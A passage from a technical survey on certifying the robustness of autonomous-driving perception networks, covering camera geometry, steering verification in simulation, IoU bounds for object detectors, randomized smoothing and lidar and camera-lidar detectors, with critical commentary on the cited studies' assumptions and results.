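Turning the camera by just one degree shifts the centre of the image by 26 pixels at a focal length of 1,500 pixels. It also brings into view parts of the scene that the recorded image does not contain, which the method has to fill in. On a set of small photographs with up to 2.5 degrees of yaw, 34% of images were certified when the missing borders were filled with black and 42% when they were filled by mirroring the image. An engineer can avoid the problem by recording a wider view than the network uses and cropping it after the rotation.

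The assumption of a flat scene matters only when the camera changes position. If the camera only rotates about its own centre, t is zero, so the formula no longer depends on the surface and the mapping holds for any scene. A certificate for a camera that shakes or tilts can therefore cover an image with a pedestrian in it. A certificate for a sideways shift can't cover such an image exactly, because how far each object moves in the image depends on its distance. If the same camera moves 10 cm sideways, a pedestrian at 27 m shifts by 5.6 pixels and a wall at 54 m by only 2.8, so the pedestrian covers a different part of the wall. Hu and colleagues account for depth with a form of randomized smoothing for camera movement, but Durand and colleagues note that this requires a point cloud of the scene.

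For a detector, the certified property must also change with the camera, because the correct box moves when the camera turns. Even a box that moves correctly can be dangerous if the next component doesn't account for the tilt. Suppose the camera sits 1.5 m above a flat road and the system infers distance from the bottom edge of the box. A pedestrian's feet at 27 m appear 83 pixels below the horizon. If a bump tilts the camera down by 1 degree, they appear 26 pixels higher, and a system that assumes a level camera calculates a distance of 39 m, an overestimate of 46%, even though the detector's box is correct.

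### Learned generators for weather and scenes

To model snow and varied road scenes, an engineer can put a learned image generator in front of the perception network, as Akinwande and colleagues did for the braking car.

Many generators use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Verifiers built for ReLU networks cannot represent it exactly. In a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* on certification against real-world shifts, Robey (2024) encloses S-shaped functions between straight segments and refines the segments as the proof requires. The experiments use handwritten digits and small photographs, which are much simpler than road scenes.

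*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses a generator to verify networks that drive in the CARLA simulator. An encoder compresses each camera image into a code of eight numbers, and a decoder turns codes back into images. The method collects the codes of images that call for a similar action, such as a left turn, and takes the smallest convex region that contains them. The verifier checks that the decoder and controller together produce the expected action everywhere in that region. To include disturbances, the encoder and decoder are retrained on images with brightness changes of up to 0.2 in either direction and motion blur of up to 6 pixels.

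This covers far more than the surroundings of one recorded image, but it needs strong assumptions. One is that a point halfway between the codes of two left-turn images decodes to another scene in which turning left is correct. Parameshwaran and Wang present this as a lemma, but their argument relies on the region being convex, which does not establish what the decoded image shows. Apart from a small added margin, the region also leaves out codes more than two standard deviations from the average, which are likely to include the unusual scenes. Their formal definition groups images by the action the controller predicts, so if it predicts a left turn for a right bend, that image joins the left-turn group and the check can still succeed.

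They also assume that replacing a real image with its reconstruction changes the controller's output by at most ε, and they aim for an ε of about 1% of the output. They can measure this change on recorded images. The proof applies to a new real image if the image's code lies in the region, the assumption holds for that image, and the proof leaves a margin of at least ε. For an image unlike the training data, there is no guarantee that the change stays within ε.

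### Steering between recorded conditions

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) verified networks that steer directly from the camera image, without an intermediate list of objects. The car drove at 20 mph in the CARLA simulator on two roads, a highway and an urban arterial. For each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons.

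At each camera position, they rendered the same view in clear conditions and with the full disturbance, and joined the two images by a straight line:

$$x(s) = x^{\text{clear}} + s\,\big(x^{\text{cond}} - x^{\text{clear}}\big), \qquad s \in [0,1].$$

The verifier bounds how far the network's steering can differ from its own output on the clear image. To keep these bounds tight, it divides the range of s into 16 parts and computes bounds for each part separately.

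A simple vehicle model determines how much deviation is acceptable. At speed v and with wheelbase L, a constant steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds moves the car sideways by

$$y = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta.$$

The car has 0.668 m (2.19 feet) of room on each side. Ghalan and colleagues set T to 1.85 seconds, based on the highway laps in which the car began to leave its lane, and this gives a tolerance of 0.84 degrees. They call a case certified if no combination of strengths along the road can make the average deviation over the whole lap exceed the tolerance.

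The verdicts were compared with three simulated laps per case, and no network was tested on a real road. Excluding the clear conditions, where the deviation is zero by definition, leaves twelve cases. The car stayed in its lane in all five certified cases, though in one it deviated by the full 2.19 feet allowed. It left the lane in five of the seven uncertified cases.

The agreement is good, but the certificate does not prove that the car stays in its lane, because a long error can still leave the lap average within tolerance. The arterial lap has 133 checked positions, 1.6 seconds apart. A steering error of ten times the tolerance at 13 consecutive positions, and none elsewhere, would average 0.98 of the tolerance and pass, even though the car would have left its lane within the first second. Ghalan and colleagues first tried judging each lap by its worst frame, but this rejected networks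 that drove well. The images also come from the recorded path, so the proof does not cover what the camera sees once the car has drifted off it.

With ten strengths at each of 133 positions, finding the worst combination takes 1,330 runs of a small network. The recorded images are fixed and the criterion is an average, so the worst combination consists of the worst strength at each position. Ghalan and colleagues therefore overstate the advantage of a proof when they emphasise that there are 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive. The proof adds certainty about the strengths between the ten tested.

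In Ghalan and colleagues' most striking result, a check at full strength alone would have passed the arterial network trained only in clear conditions, because its average deviation was 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 in full low sun. The check over the whole range rejected the network in both conditions, because the deviation peaked at 1.01 in fog (s = 0.41) and 1.87 in low sun (s = 0.60). The car left its lane on every lap in full fog and full low sun, although the criterion predicted that it would stay in its lane at full strength. They attribute these failures to the intermediate peaks, but the failures are evidence that the criterion missed something at full strength. Nobody has yet driven at the intermediate strengths, which Ghalan and colleagues leave for future work.

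The network drove well without a certificate in only two cases, fog and night, both with the arterial network trained in all four conditions. Its average deviation stayed within the tolerance at every strength of fog or darkness that was uniform along the road, but reached 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance when the strength varied from one position to the next. The simulator applies each condition evenly, whereas real fog is often patchy, so the failure to certify may be more relevant to a real road than the successful laps suggest.

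### Measuring the fidelity of the image model

Using physical parameters excludes most of the impossible images in a norm ball, but the function G_x still does not reproduce real physical changes exactly.

In the standard physical model of fog, for example, an object at distance d keeps a share e^(−ad) of its contrast, where a is the density of the fog. With a = 0.05 per metre, an object at 10 m keeps 61% and one at 50 m keeps 8%. In fog half as dense, they would keep 78% and 29%. The straight-line blend at s = 0.5 gives 80% and 54%, so the object at 50 m has almost twice the contrast it should. No value of s gives the right contrast at both distances.

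Ghalan and colleagues tried this physical model too. It explained 85% of the variation in CARLA's fog images of the road, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog. The engineer therefore has to compare the network's outputs as well as the pixel values. CARLA's fog is itself a model, so this test compared one simulation with another.

A real test needs pairs of recordings that differ only in the change being tested. Ghalan and colleagues rejected a dataset of real roads in good and bad weather because each pair came from two separate drives, with different viewpoints and traffic. For many changes, an engineer can make better pairs with a stationary camera.

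| Change | What the proof assumes | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | One gain for the whole image and a known tone curve | Record a still scene at several known exposures |
| Blur | The right kernel for each part of the image | Record a point of light at several positions and temperatures |
| Camera rotation | Known focal length and lens distortion | Turn the camera by known angles on a mount |
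| Camera shift | A flat scene | Move the camera along a rail in front of real objects |
| Fog or snow | A blend or generator that matches real weather | Leave a camera in one place as the weather changes |

For each pair, the engineer searches for the parameters κ that bring G_x(κ) closest to the real altered image. The difference that remains at each pixel is the residual. The engineer then runs the network on both images and compares the outputs in the units of the contract, such as the height of the pedestrian's box. If the car tolerates a 10% change in box height, a model that reproduces the pixels to within two grey levels but changes the height by 15% is not good enough.

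If the residual never exceeds r, the engineer can include it in the proof by allowing every pixel to vary by r on top of the physical change. The certificate then covers every real image that the image model matches to within r. However, this margin can greatly reduce the number of images that can be certified. For brightness changes of up to 0.1, Elboher and colleagues proved the Airbus classifier robust on 1,073 of 1,097 images. When they also allowed each pixel to vary by 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, they proved it robust on only 194 and found counterexamples for 371. An accurate image model is therefore useful even if the engineer adds a margin for its errors.

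Recordings can show that r is large enough only for the conditions they sample. If the model matches all of 300 independent recordings to within r, then with 95% confidence it differs by more than r on at most 1% of recordings made under the same conditions.

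## Certifying camera object detectors

The detector in the braking car selects boxes from thousands of candidates, and the number it returns can change from frame to frame, whereas most of the networks in the previous section return a single class or a steering command. A certificate for the detector has to cover both the network that proposes the candidates and the procedure that selects among them.

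### From candidates to detections

A YOLO detector lays grids over the image and proposes several boxes for each cell. Liu and colleagues count 25,200 candidate boxes for a 640 by 640 pixel image. Each box has four numbers for position and size, a confidence score and a score for every class. With the 80 classes of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the detector produces more than two million outputs per image.

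The usual selection procedure is non-maximum suppression (NMS). It discards every candidate below a confidence threshold, keeps the most confident of the rest, and removes all others of the same class whose IoU with it reaches a set limit. It repeats the last two steps with the remaining candidates until none are left.

NMS can turn a tiny change in confidence into a large error. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. Candidate A covers all but the lowest 5 pixels and has a confidence of 0.62. Candidate B covers only the top 45 pixels and has a confidence of 0.60. The IoU of A and B is 0.47, which is above the limit of 0.45 that Liu and colleagues use, so NMS keeps A and removes B. If noise lowers A's confidence to 0.60 and raises B's to 0.61, NMS keeps B and removes A. The detected box is then only 45 pixels high, which more than doubles the distance estimated from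 its height. Neither candidate has moved, so a proof that A stays in place would not rule out this error.

Network size is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation through a full YOLO network can need more than 5,000 GB of memory. IoU is also awkward to verify because it is a ratio of areas and verifiers work best with linear functions.

### Four failures to exclude

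A detector can miss an object, misplace its box, give it the wrong class or report an object that isn't there. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, turn these failures into logical conditions. They treat a badly misplaced box as a missed object. If the image has true boxes G₁, G₂, … and the detector outputs boxes D₁, D₂, …, the main condition for missing nothing is

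$$\forall i\ \exists j:\ \text{IoU}(G_i, D_j) > \tau.$$

To exclude wrong classes, the same box D_j must also have the class of G_i. To exclude false objects, every output box must match some true box in position and class.

These definitions allow any number of objects, but the networks that Elboher, Raviv and colleagues verify always output exactly one box for an image with one object. Such a network can only err by putting that box in the wrong place, so missed and false objects become the same failure. They affect braking very differently, since a missed object can cause a collision and a false one causes ghost braking.

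Having only one box also allows separate proofs of position and class. With several boxes, the position proof for a pedestrian could rely on a correctly placed box labelled "cyclist", while the class proof relied on a misplaced box labelled "pedestrian".

### Working out an IoU bound by hand

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) describes the runway method, VerifIoU. An ordinary verifier first computes an interval for each edge of the predicted box. VerifIoU then finds the lowest IoU of any box whose edges lie within those intervals.

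Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and each predicted edge may lie up to 5 pixels to either side of the true one. Moving an edge towards its true position never lowers the IoU, whatever the other edges do. The lowest IoU therefore occurs with every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check. Three of them show the range of cases:

- If all edges move inwards, the box measures 90 by 90 and the IoU is 8,100/10,000 = 0.81.
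- If all edges move outwards, it measures 110 by 110 and the IoU is 10,000/12,100, or about 0.83.
- If the box shifts 5 pixels right and 5 down, the IoU is 9,025/10,975, or about 0.82.

None of the other 13 gives a lower value, so the worst-case IoU is 0.81.

Plain interval arithmetic gives a much weaker bound. The shared area is at least 8,100 and the predicted box's area is at most 12,100, so the combined area is at most 10,000 + 12,100 − 8,100 = 14,000. This gives a bound of 8,100/14,000, or about 0.58. No possible predicted box has a ratio this low, because the box with the smallest shared area is also the smallest box.

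The same 5-pixel error at each edge lowers the IoU more for a small object. For a box of 20 by 20 pixels, the worst-case IoU is 0.25. Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern on a landing approach, with their detector unstable when the aircraft was too far from the runway. The braking car's IoU threshold of 0.91 is also hard to meet for large boxes, since each edge of a 100-pixel box could move by only 2.3 pixels.

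Cohen and colleagues tested small networks that output only four box coordinates, so their certificates cover position but not class or confidence. They used about 40 synthetic runway images of 256 by 256 pixels and required an IoU of at least 0.5. When every pixel could vary by 0.0006 on a scale of 0 to 1, the exact IoU bound certified 75% of the boxes and interval arithmetic certified 2.8%. At 0.0008, the exact bound certified 27.8% and interval arithmetic certified none.

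A budget of 0.0008 is a fifth of a grey level. If a network received whole grey values straight from an 8-bit camera, the original would be the only image within that budget that the camera could produce. Resized images have fractional values, so the certificate can cover some images besides the original, but the budget is still about 55 times smaller than the 11.2 grey levels derived earlier for a camera with ordinary noise.

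Elboher, Raviv and colleagues express the IoU condition as extra network layers. Instead of dividing the shared area A_I by the combined area A_U, they check whether

$$A_I - \tau A_U > 0,$$

which is true exactly when the IoU exceeds τ. They can then give the extended network to α,β-CROWN. Brückner and colleagues object that this approach suffers from loose bounds on maximum, minimum and division. The division is in fact gone, but each area is still a product of two varying lengths, which a verifier has to approximate.

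Elboher, Raviv and colleagues report that their method solves significantly more cases than interval methods. One of their networks detects German traffic signs in 64-by-64-pixel images and classifies 83.2% of them correctly. Their runway network has a mean IoU of only 0.52 on unaltered images, so many of its boxes probably already fall below an IoU threshold of 0.5.

A certified box may also feed another network. In the landing system that Cohen and colleagues consider, a second network receives the part of the image around the detected box and finds the runway's corners. They combine their result with an earlier verification of such a network by taking the smaller of the two noise budgets. For full certification, that budget is one hundred-millionth of the pixel range. They call this combination naive, and it also does not account for the second network receiving a different crop when the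 box moves. The safety argument for a car that crops traffic signs for a separate classifier would have the same gap.

### IoUCert and the 169 candidate points

SSD and YOLO don't predict edges directly. They start from preset boxes called anchors, and the network predicts how far to move each anchor's centre and how much to scale its width and height. In YOLOv2, for example, the width is

$$w = p\,e^{o}\,s,$$

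where p is the anchor's width in grid cells, o is the network's output and s is the size of a cell in pixels. Since w always rises with o, an interval for o gives an exact interval for w.

A verifier loses precision when it converts centre and size into four separate edges. Suppose the centre of the 100-pixel box can move by 2.5 pixels horizontally and vertically, and its width and height can each vary from 95 to 105 pixels. Each edge can then move by 5 pixels, so treating the edges separately again gives a worst-case IoU of 0.81. That value requires a box 90 pixels wide, but the width never falls below 95, and the true worst-case IoU is 0.90.

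IoUCert, the method of Brückner and colleagues, searches over the box's corners but keeps the limits on centre and size. For the left edge z₀ and the right edge z₂, these are

$$2c_{\min} \le z_0 + z_2 \le 2c_{\max}, \qquad w_{\min} \le z_2 - z_0 \le w_{\max}.$$

On a graph of z₀ against z₂, the permitted values form a rectangle rotated by 45 degrees. The highest and lowest IoU can occur only at the rectangle's four corners, at up to eight points where its sides cross the true position of an edge, or at the point where both edges are exactly right. That makes 13 candidates for the horizontal edges and 13 for the vertical ones, or 169 combinations. IoUCert discards the impossible ones and calculates the IoU of the rest.

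IoUCert also has to allow for changes in which box scores highest. If box 1 has a confidence between 0.5 and 0.9, and box 2 between 0.7 and 0.8, either could come first. A third box that never exceeds 0.6 can be ruled out, because box 2 always scores higher. IoUCert keeps every box that might come first and returns "robust" only if all of them have enough overlap, enough confidence and the right class. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier Venus splits the problem into smaller parts.

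For each model, Brückner and colleagues ran IoUCert on 50 images that the model had detected correctly. The table gives the number proved robust and, in brackets, the mean time per image, including images that were not robust.

| Detector | Change | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128×128 | Brightness | 40 (731 s) | 9 (458 s) | 0 (222 s) |
| SSD, 128×128 | Contrast | 42 (359 s) | 30 (886 s) | 14 (743 s) |
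| YOLOv2, reduced | Brightness | 47 (24 s) | 28 (39 s) | 4 (10 s) |
| YOLOv2, reduced | Contrast | 50 (9 s) | 48 (33 s) | 36 (36 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64×64 | Brightness | 50 (20 s) | 50 (56 s) | 47 (90 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64×64 | Contrast | 50 (16 s) | 50 (39 s) | 49 (59 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64×64 | Motion blur | 50 (4 s) | 50 (17 s) | 50 (32 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128×128 | Brightness | 50 (191 s) | 42 (381 s) | 40 (593 s) |
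| YOLOv3-tiny, 128×128 | Contrast | 50 (168 s) | 43 (350 s) | 40 (429 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128×128 | Motion blur | 50 (11 s) | 50 (75 s) | 50 (153 s) |

Of the cases that did not pass, only three ran out of time, all for SSD at a brightness budget of 0.5. The verifier refuted the others. SSD has 11.3 million parameters and YOLOv3-tiny has 8.7 million, which is large for complete verification. If the 50 images are a random sample of those the model detects correctly, then wherever all 50 passed, we can be 95% confident that at least 94% of such images are robust.

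Each change in the table is controlled by a single number, such as the amount of brightness. None lets pixels vary independently, so these certificates don't cover sensor noise. The largest brightness budgets have no clear physical meaning. At a budget of 1, IoUCert still proved 28 of the 50 images robust for the smaller YOLOv3 model. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a real camera image would then be completely white, with no visible runway. The brightness model evidently lets values rise beyond white, as in the test of the Airbus classifier.

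Changing the network helped far more than tightening the IoU bound. Brückner and colleagues compared YOLOv3 models with average pooling and with the original max-pooling at 64 by 64 pixels. At a brightness budget of 0.3, they proved all 50 images robust with average pooling, in 56 seconds on average. With max-pooling they proved 15, and 33 ran out of time. Detection accuracy hardly differed, with a mean average precision of 86.6% and 86.9% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. (Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct.)

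They also ran their framework with the looser bound of Cohen and colleagues. Their new bound was more than 50% tighter, but total time was about the same. For SSD, it was 731 seconds against 739 at a brightness budget of 0.1, and 405 against 390 at 0.05. Splitting the problem makes up for the looser bound, which is also quicker to compute.

The restriction to one object per image is the most serious limit for driving. Brückner and colleagues replace NMS with a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring box. They argue that this loses no generality, but their argument shows only that the rule is at least as accurate as other selection procedures when there is one object. If the deployed detector uses ordinary NMS, it may output a false box elsewhere in the image along with the correct one, and the certificate would still be valid. If the vehicle used the same rule instead, it would detect only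 one road user at a time.

The images are also very different from those of a driving camera. SSD and YOLOv3 detect runways, and the reduced YOLOv2 model detects objects in general photographs. Shrinking a frame from SMIRK's camera to 128 pixels wide would reduce a pedestrian's height from 100 pixels to 17, and an error of one pixel would then change the estimated distance by about 6%. Newer YOLO versions contain attention layers or work without anchors, and Brückner and colleagues describe these designs as still highly challenging for verifiers.

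### Certifying a complete detector by sampling

Sampling-based methods can treat the detector, including NMS, as a black box. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) extends randomized smoothing to boxes. The method runs the detector on 2,000 noisy copies of an image and takes the median of each box coordinate. The median is harder to disturb than an average, which a few wildly wrong boxes can shift a long way.

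If an attacker changes the image by an L2 distance of at most ε, and the added noise has standard deviation σ, the median stays between two percentiles of the values from the original image's noisy copies:

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Chiang and colleagues use ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If the middle 85% of the noisy copies agree on the left edge to within 4 pixels, no permitted attack can move the smoothed left edge outside that range. The actual interval is somewhat wider, to allow for sampling error at 99.999% confidence. With an interval for each edge, they check the same 16 boxes as in the hand calculation. They treat the class as a fifth coordinate and certify it only if its upper and lower limits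 agree.

The method must match boxes across copies. If the detector finds a dog in only some copies, every later box in the list moves down one place, and the median may mix coordinates from different objects. Chiang and colleagues therefore group boxes by class and image region and sort each group by position. Grouping by class keeps inconsistent dog detections from affecting the certificates for cars.

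Smoothing lowered YOLOv3's average precision on 5,000 COCO images from 48.7% to 32.0%, and the certified average precision was 4.2%. Without a denoising network in front of the detector, certified average precision was only 0.4%. Under attack, the share of objects found fell by only 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues conclude from this that the certificate is probably very loose. That is plausible, but the attack may also be weak, because it estimates its direction from only five noisy samples at each step. The method runs the detector 2,000 times per frame, so a car processing ten frames a second would need to run it 20,000 times a second.

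Liu and colleagues leave the detector unchanged. They choose a probability distribution for the noise, run the detector on 35,000 noisy copies of the image, and calculate a range for each output. With 99% confidence, at least 99% of noisy images produce outputs that all lie within these ranges. An optimisation program then checks NMS for every combination of outputs in the ranges. It searches for one candidate that always has the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap with the true box, and that cannot be suppressed by a badly placed candidate. Candidate A in the earlier example would fail because B can overtake it.

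If the check fails, the method uses another 2,000 samples to rule out outputs that the detector is unlikely to produce, then repeats the check. A pass after one such round guarantees, with 98% confidence, that the detector loses the object in at most 2% of noisy images.

They tested YOLO models of practical size on 527 objects in 100 COCO images. Their reported rates for YOLO11x imply that they certified about 374 objects against uniform noise of up to one grey level, and about 325 against noise of up to two. They then tried a million random noisy images for each object. Depending on the model and noise level, up to 1.4% of the certified objects failed at least once. They avoided higher noise levels because a few random samples were then enough to find failures. Uniform noise of up to two grey levels has a standard deviation of 1.15 grey levels, so it is milder than the noise of 2 grey levels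 in the earlier camera example.

Brückner and colleagues object that this method "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". They are right if a certificate must hold for every input in the set, because the method's guarantee allows 2% failures. But Liu and colleagues state that their method cannot give deterministic guarantees and that it depends on the assumed noise distribution. They aim to cover sensor noise and do not claim to rule out attacks. For small networks, they also describe a variant that uses formal verification instead of sampling.

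A simpler test can provide the same statistical guarantee. If an engineer draws 194 independent noisy images from the chosen distribution and the detector finds the object in all of them, the failure rate is at most 2% with 98% confidence, because 0.98¹⁹⁴ is just under 0.02. The 37,000 samples and the analysis of NMS therefore need another justification. One possible justification is that the method is stricter, because NMS must succeed for every combination of outputs in the ranges. It failed to certify between 3% and 15% of the objects that had passed all million random tests. The calculated ranges can also be used to check other properties, such as the absence of false objects, for which Liu and colleagues describe a separate version of the method.

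They also tried 40 images from their own autonomous vehicles, which they annotated by hand. The noise was at most one third or two thirds of a grey level. Every object they certified passed the random tests, but results for such small noise are little evidence of how the detector would perform with a real camera.

At a failure rate of 2% per frame, the braking car could miss a pedestrian in about one frame every five seconds. As with SMIRK's misses, scattered failures would do little harm, but noise that repeats in every frame, such as a fixed pattern from a hot sensor, could hide the pedestrian for much longer.

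### From a box property to a driving property

The YOLO benchmark in the verifier competition sets a weaker requirement than any of these methods. According to Brückner and colleagues, its properties cover specific anchor boxes and class predictions, not the complete detection process. A candidate can keep its class and confidence while its box shrinks to half the pedestrian's height, or while NMS removes it in favour of a worse candidate. The table compares what a successful proof excludes.

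| Method | Missed object | Misplaced box | Wrong class | False object | What the proof is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition's YOLO property | Before NMS only | No | Yes | No | Candidates of a reduced network |
| Cohen and colleagues | As a misplaced box | Yes | No | No | Network with one box |
| Elboher, Raviv and colleagues | As a misplaced box | Yes | Yes | No second box possible | Network with one box |
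| Brückner and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Highest-scoring box, one object |
| Chiang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limits the number of boxes | Smoothed detector, with NMS |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | In a separate version | Original detector, with NMS, for most noisy images |

For the braking car, the property should apply to the final output after NMS. It should require that every pedestrian in or near the car's path has at least one box that is in the right place, has an acceptable class and is at least 0.91 times the true height. It should also require that every box in the car's path corresponds to a real obstacle. Calling a pedestrian a cyclist may be harmless if the car brakes for both, so which classes are acceptable should depend on how the planner uses the label.

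The first part is close to what Liu and colleagues check, with a limit on height in place of IoU. For each pedestrian, a proof needs to find only one suitable candidate that no unsuitable one can suppress. The second part holds if every candidate in the path that matches no real obstacle stays below the confidence threshold, because NMS immediately discards candidates below it. This requires no IoU calculation, but it does require an upper bound on confidence for what may be thousands of candidates. Proving either part for every image in the set would require a verifier to compute sound bounds for a full-size detector, but the largest detectors in IoUCert's tests took images of only 128 by 128 pixels.

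## Certifying lidar detectors and camera-lidar fusion

Lidar measures distance directly, so a car with lidar doesn't need to infer a pedestrian's distance from the height of a bounding box. But a neural network usually still has to find the pedestrian in the scan, and a scan is harder to encode for a verifier than an image.

### Points that move, vanish and appear

An image has a fixed grid of values, but a lidar scan, or point cloud, is an unordered set of points, so the network's output must not depend on the order in which they are listed. PointNet, the basis of many later networks, ensures this by processing each point separately and then taking the maximum of each feature over all the points. This step is max-pooling over thousands of inputs, where an image network usually pools only a few, and verifiers bound it poorly.

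The number of points can also change, for example when rain absorbs a beam, so the perturbation set needs a separate allowance for missing points.

Many driving detectors add another difficulty by sorting the points into small boxes (voxels) or vertical columns (pillars), because the network's input jumps whenever a point crosses a boundary, however small the movement. Suppose the pillars are 10 cm wide and each point may shift by up to 2 cm along either horizontal axis. If the points are evenly spread, 64% of them lie within 2 cm of a boundary and can cross into another pillar. For a pedestrian with 50 points, about 32 could change pillar, which gives more than four billion possible groupings.

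### 3DCertify

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduces 3DCertify, presented as the first verifier for point cloud models. It mainly handles changes that move all the points together: rotation, shearing (points slide sideways in proportion to their height), tapering (the object narrows towards one end) and twisting (the rotation angle grows with height).

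Rotation by an angle θ about the vertical axis moves a point's x coordinate to x cos θ − y sin θ. A verifier needs straight-line bounds on this curve, and 3DCertify gets them from a first-order Taylor approximation:

$$x' = x - y\,\theta + R.$$

Interval arithmetic then bounds the error R. For a point at x = y = 1 and rotations of up to 90 degrees either way, the bounds are −2.47 and 1.23, which are too wide to be useful for an object scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1. For rotations of up to 1 degree, they are −0.00016 and 0. 3DCertify therefore splits a large rotation into steps of 2 degrees and certifies each step. A range of ±5 degrees takes 5 steps for rotation about one axis and 125 for rotation about three.

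The existing verifier DeepPoly propagates the bounds through the network. Lorenz and colleagues tightened its bound for max-pooling by pooling the neurons in groups of up to ten and then pooling the results.

The tests used PointNet classifiers and 100 objects from ModelNet40, a collection of shapes in 40 categories such as tables and aeroplanes. The table gives the share of correctly classified objects that 3DCertify certified, with 64 points per object. Its results for rotations used splitting.

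| Change | Smaller range | Certified | Larger range | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, vertical axis | ±20° | 96.7% | ±60° | 95.7% |
| Rotation, two axes | ±5° | 89.1% | ±10° | 73.9% |
| Rotation, three axes | ±2° | 69.6% | ±5° | 58.7% |
| Shearing | ±0.02 | 93.5% | ±0.03 | 70.7% |
| Tapering | ±0.1 | 81.5% | ±0.2 | 28.3% |
| Twisting | ±10 | 76.1% | ±20 | 23.9% |

Larger point clouds were harder to certify. For rotations of ±3 degrees without splitting, the certified share fell from 97.5% with 16 points to 37.1% with 1,024. With DeepPoly's own max-pooling bound, the share at 1,024 points was only 28.1%.

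The relevant test for sensor noise lets every point shift independently by up to 0.01 in each coordinate. 3DCertify certified none of the objects for a normally trained network. For a network trained to be certifiable, it certified 91.4%, though accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.6%. Because of the scaling, 0.01 corresponds to about 2.5 cm for a car 4.5 m long but only 0.9 cm for a pedestrian 1.7 m tall. This shift would cover only the lower of the two published accuracy figures for the Velodyne HDL-64E (2 cm) for the car, and neither figure for the pedestrian.

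### From one object to a road scene

A shape classifier receives an object already cut out, centred and scaled, and always assigns it one of 40 categories. A detector has to find the object among all the points of a street scene, so it can miss the object or misplace its box, and a classifier's certificate covers neither error.

3DCertify models rotation by turning a fixed set of points. When a real car turns, the lidar stops hitting one side and begins to hit another, so some points vanish and new ones appear. A certificate for ±60 degrees therefore doesn't cover a car that turns by 60 degrees in front of the sensor. 3DCertify shows that its Taylor bounds scale to driving scans with up to 300,000 points, but those bounds describe only the network's input. It also leaves out PointNet's T-Nets, which align the input and improve accuracy, because verifiers of this kind cannot bound them efficiently.

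### COMMIT

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors that combine a camera with a lidar. It uses the CARLA simulator to render how the image and the scan change together when the car ahead turns or moves, including the surfaces that come into view. The car may rotate by up to 30 degrees either way, or stand anywhere between 10 and 15 m from a reference point on the test vehicle.

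COMMIT smooths the detector by taking medians over noisy copies, as Chiang and colleagues did for camera boxes, but the noise level σ can differ between the image and the scan. It divides the rotation range into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees. For each step, it measures the Euclidean distance between the images at the two ends (M_x) and between the scans (M_p). At any angle within the step, the smoothed confidence cannot fall below a certain percentile of the noisy results at the sampled end:

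$$q = \Phi(-s), \qquad s = \sqrt{(M_x/\sigma_x)^2 + (M_p/\sigma_p)^2}.$$

If both noise levels are 0.25, the image changes by 0.1 and the scan changes by 0.075, then s is 0.5 and q is 31%. If the 31st percentile of confidence is at least 0.8, the smoothed detector reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8 throughout the step. In practice, COMMIT uses a slightly lower percentile because it draws only 1,000 noisy copies. COMMIT finds an interval for each box coordinate in the same way, then uses these intervals to compute a lower bound on the IoU of the three-dimensional boxes.

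The proof assumes that the data never change more within a step than between the step's two ends. Huang and colleagues found this hard to prove and checked it on simulated images from six locations. They did not report a similar check for lidar scans, where the assumption is more doubtful. As the car turns, a beam that was hitting its edge can miss it and hit whatever is behind it, perhaps many metres away. The distance formula also requires both scans to have the same number of points in a matching order.

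In the 2025 conference version, Huang and colleagues added a third fusion detector, MVX-Net. The table covers 62 scenarios for rotation and 62 for distance. Each cell gives the number of scenarios with a certified confidence of at least 0.8, followed by the number with a certified IoU of at least 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | ±10° | ±20° | ±30° | 10–11 m | 10–13 m | 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
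| MonoCon | Camera | 47 / 0 | 47 / 0 | 47 / 0 | 40 / 26 | 32 / 0 | 17 / 0 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0 / 62 | 0 / 62 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 55 / 62 | 31 / 43 | 31 / 33 | 42 / 49 | 40 / 30 | 38 / 30 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 62 / 0 | 62 / 0 | 62 / 0 | 34 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 62 / 0 | 62 / 0 | 99.71% / 0 | 62 / 0 | 61 / 0 | 53 / 0 |

The 99.71% entry must be an error, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of scenarios and it exceeds the 93.55% of scenarios in which the smoothed detector withstood an actual attack.

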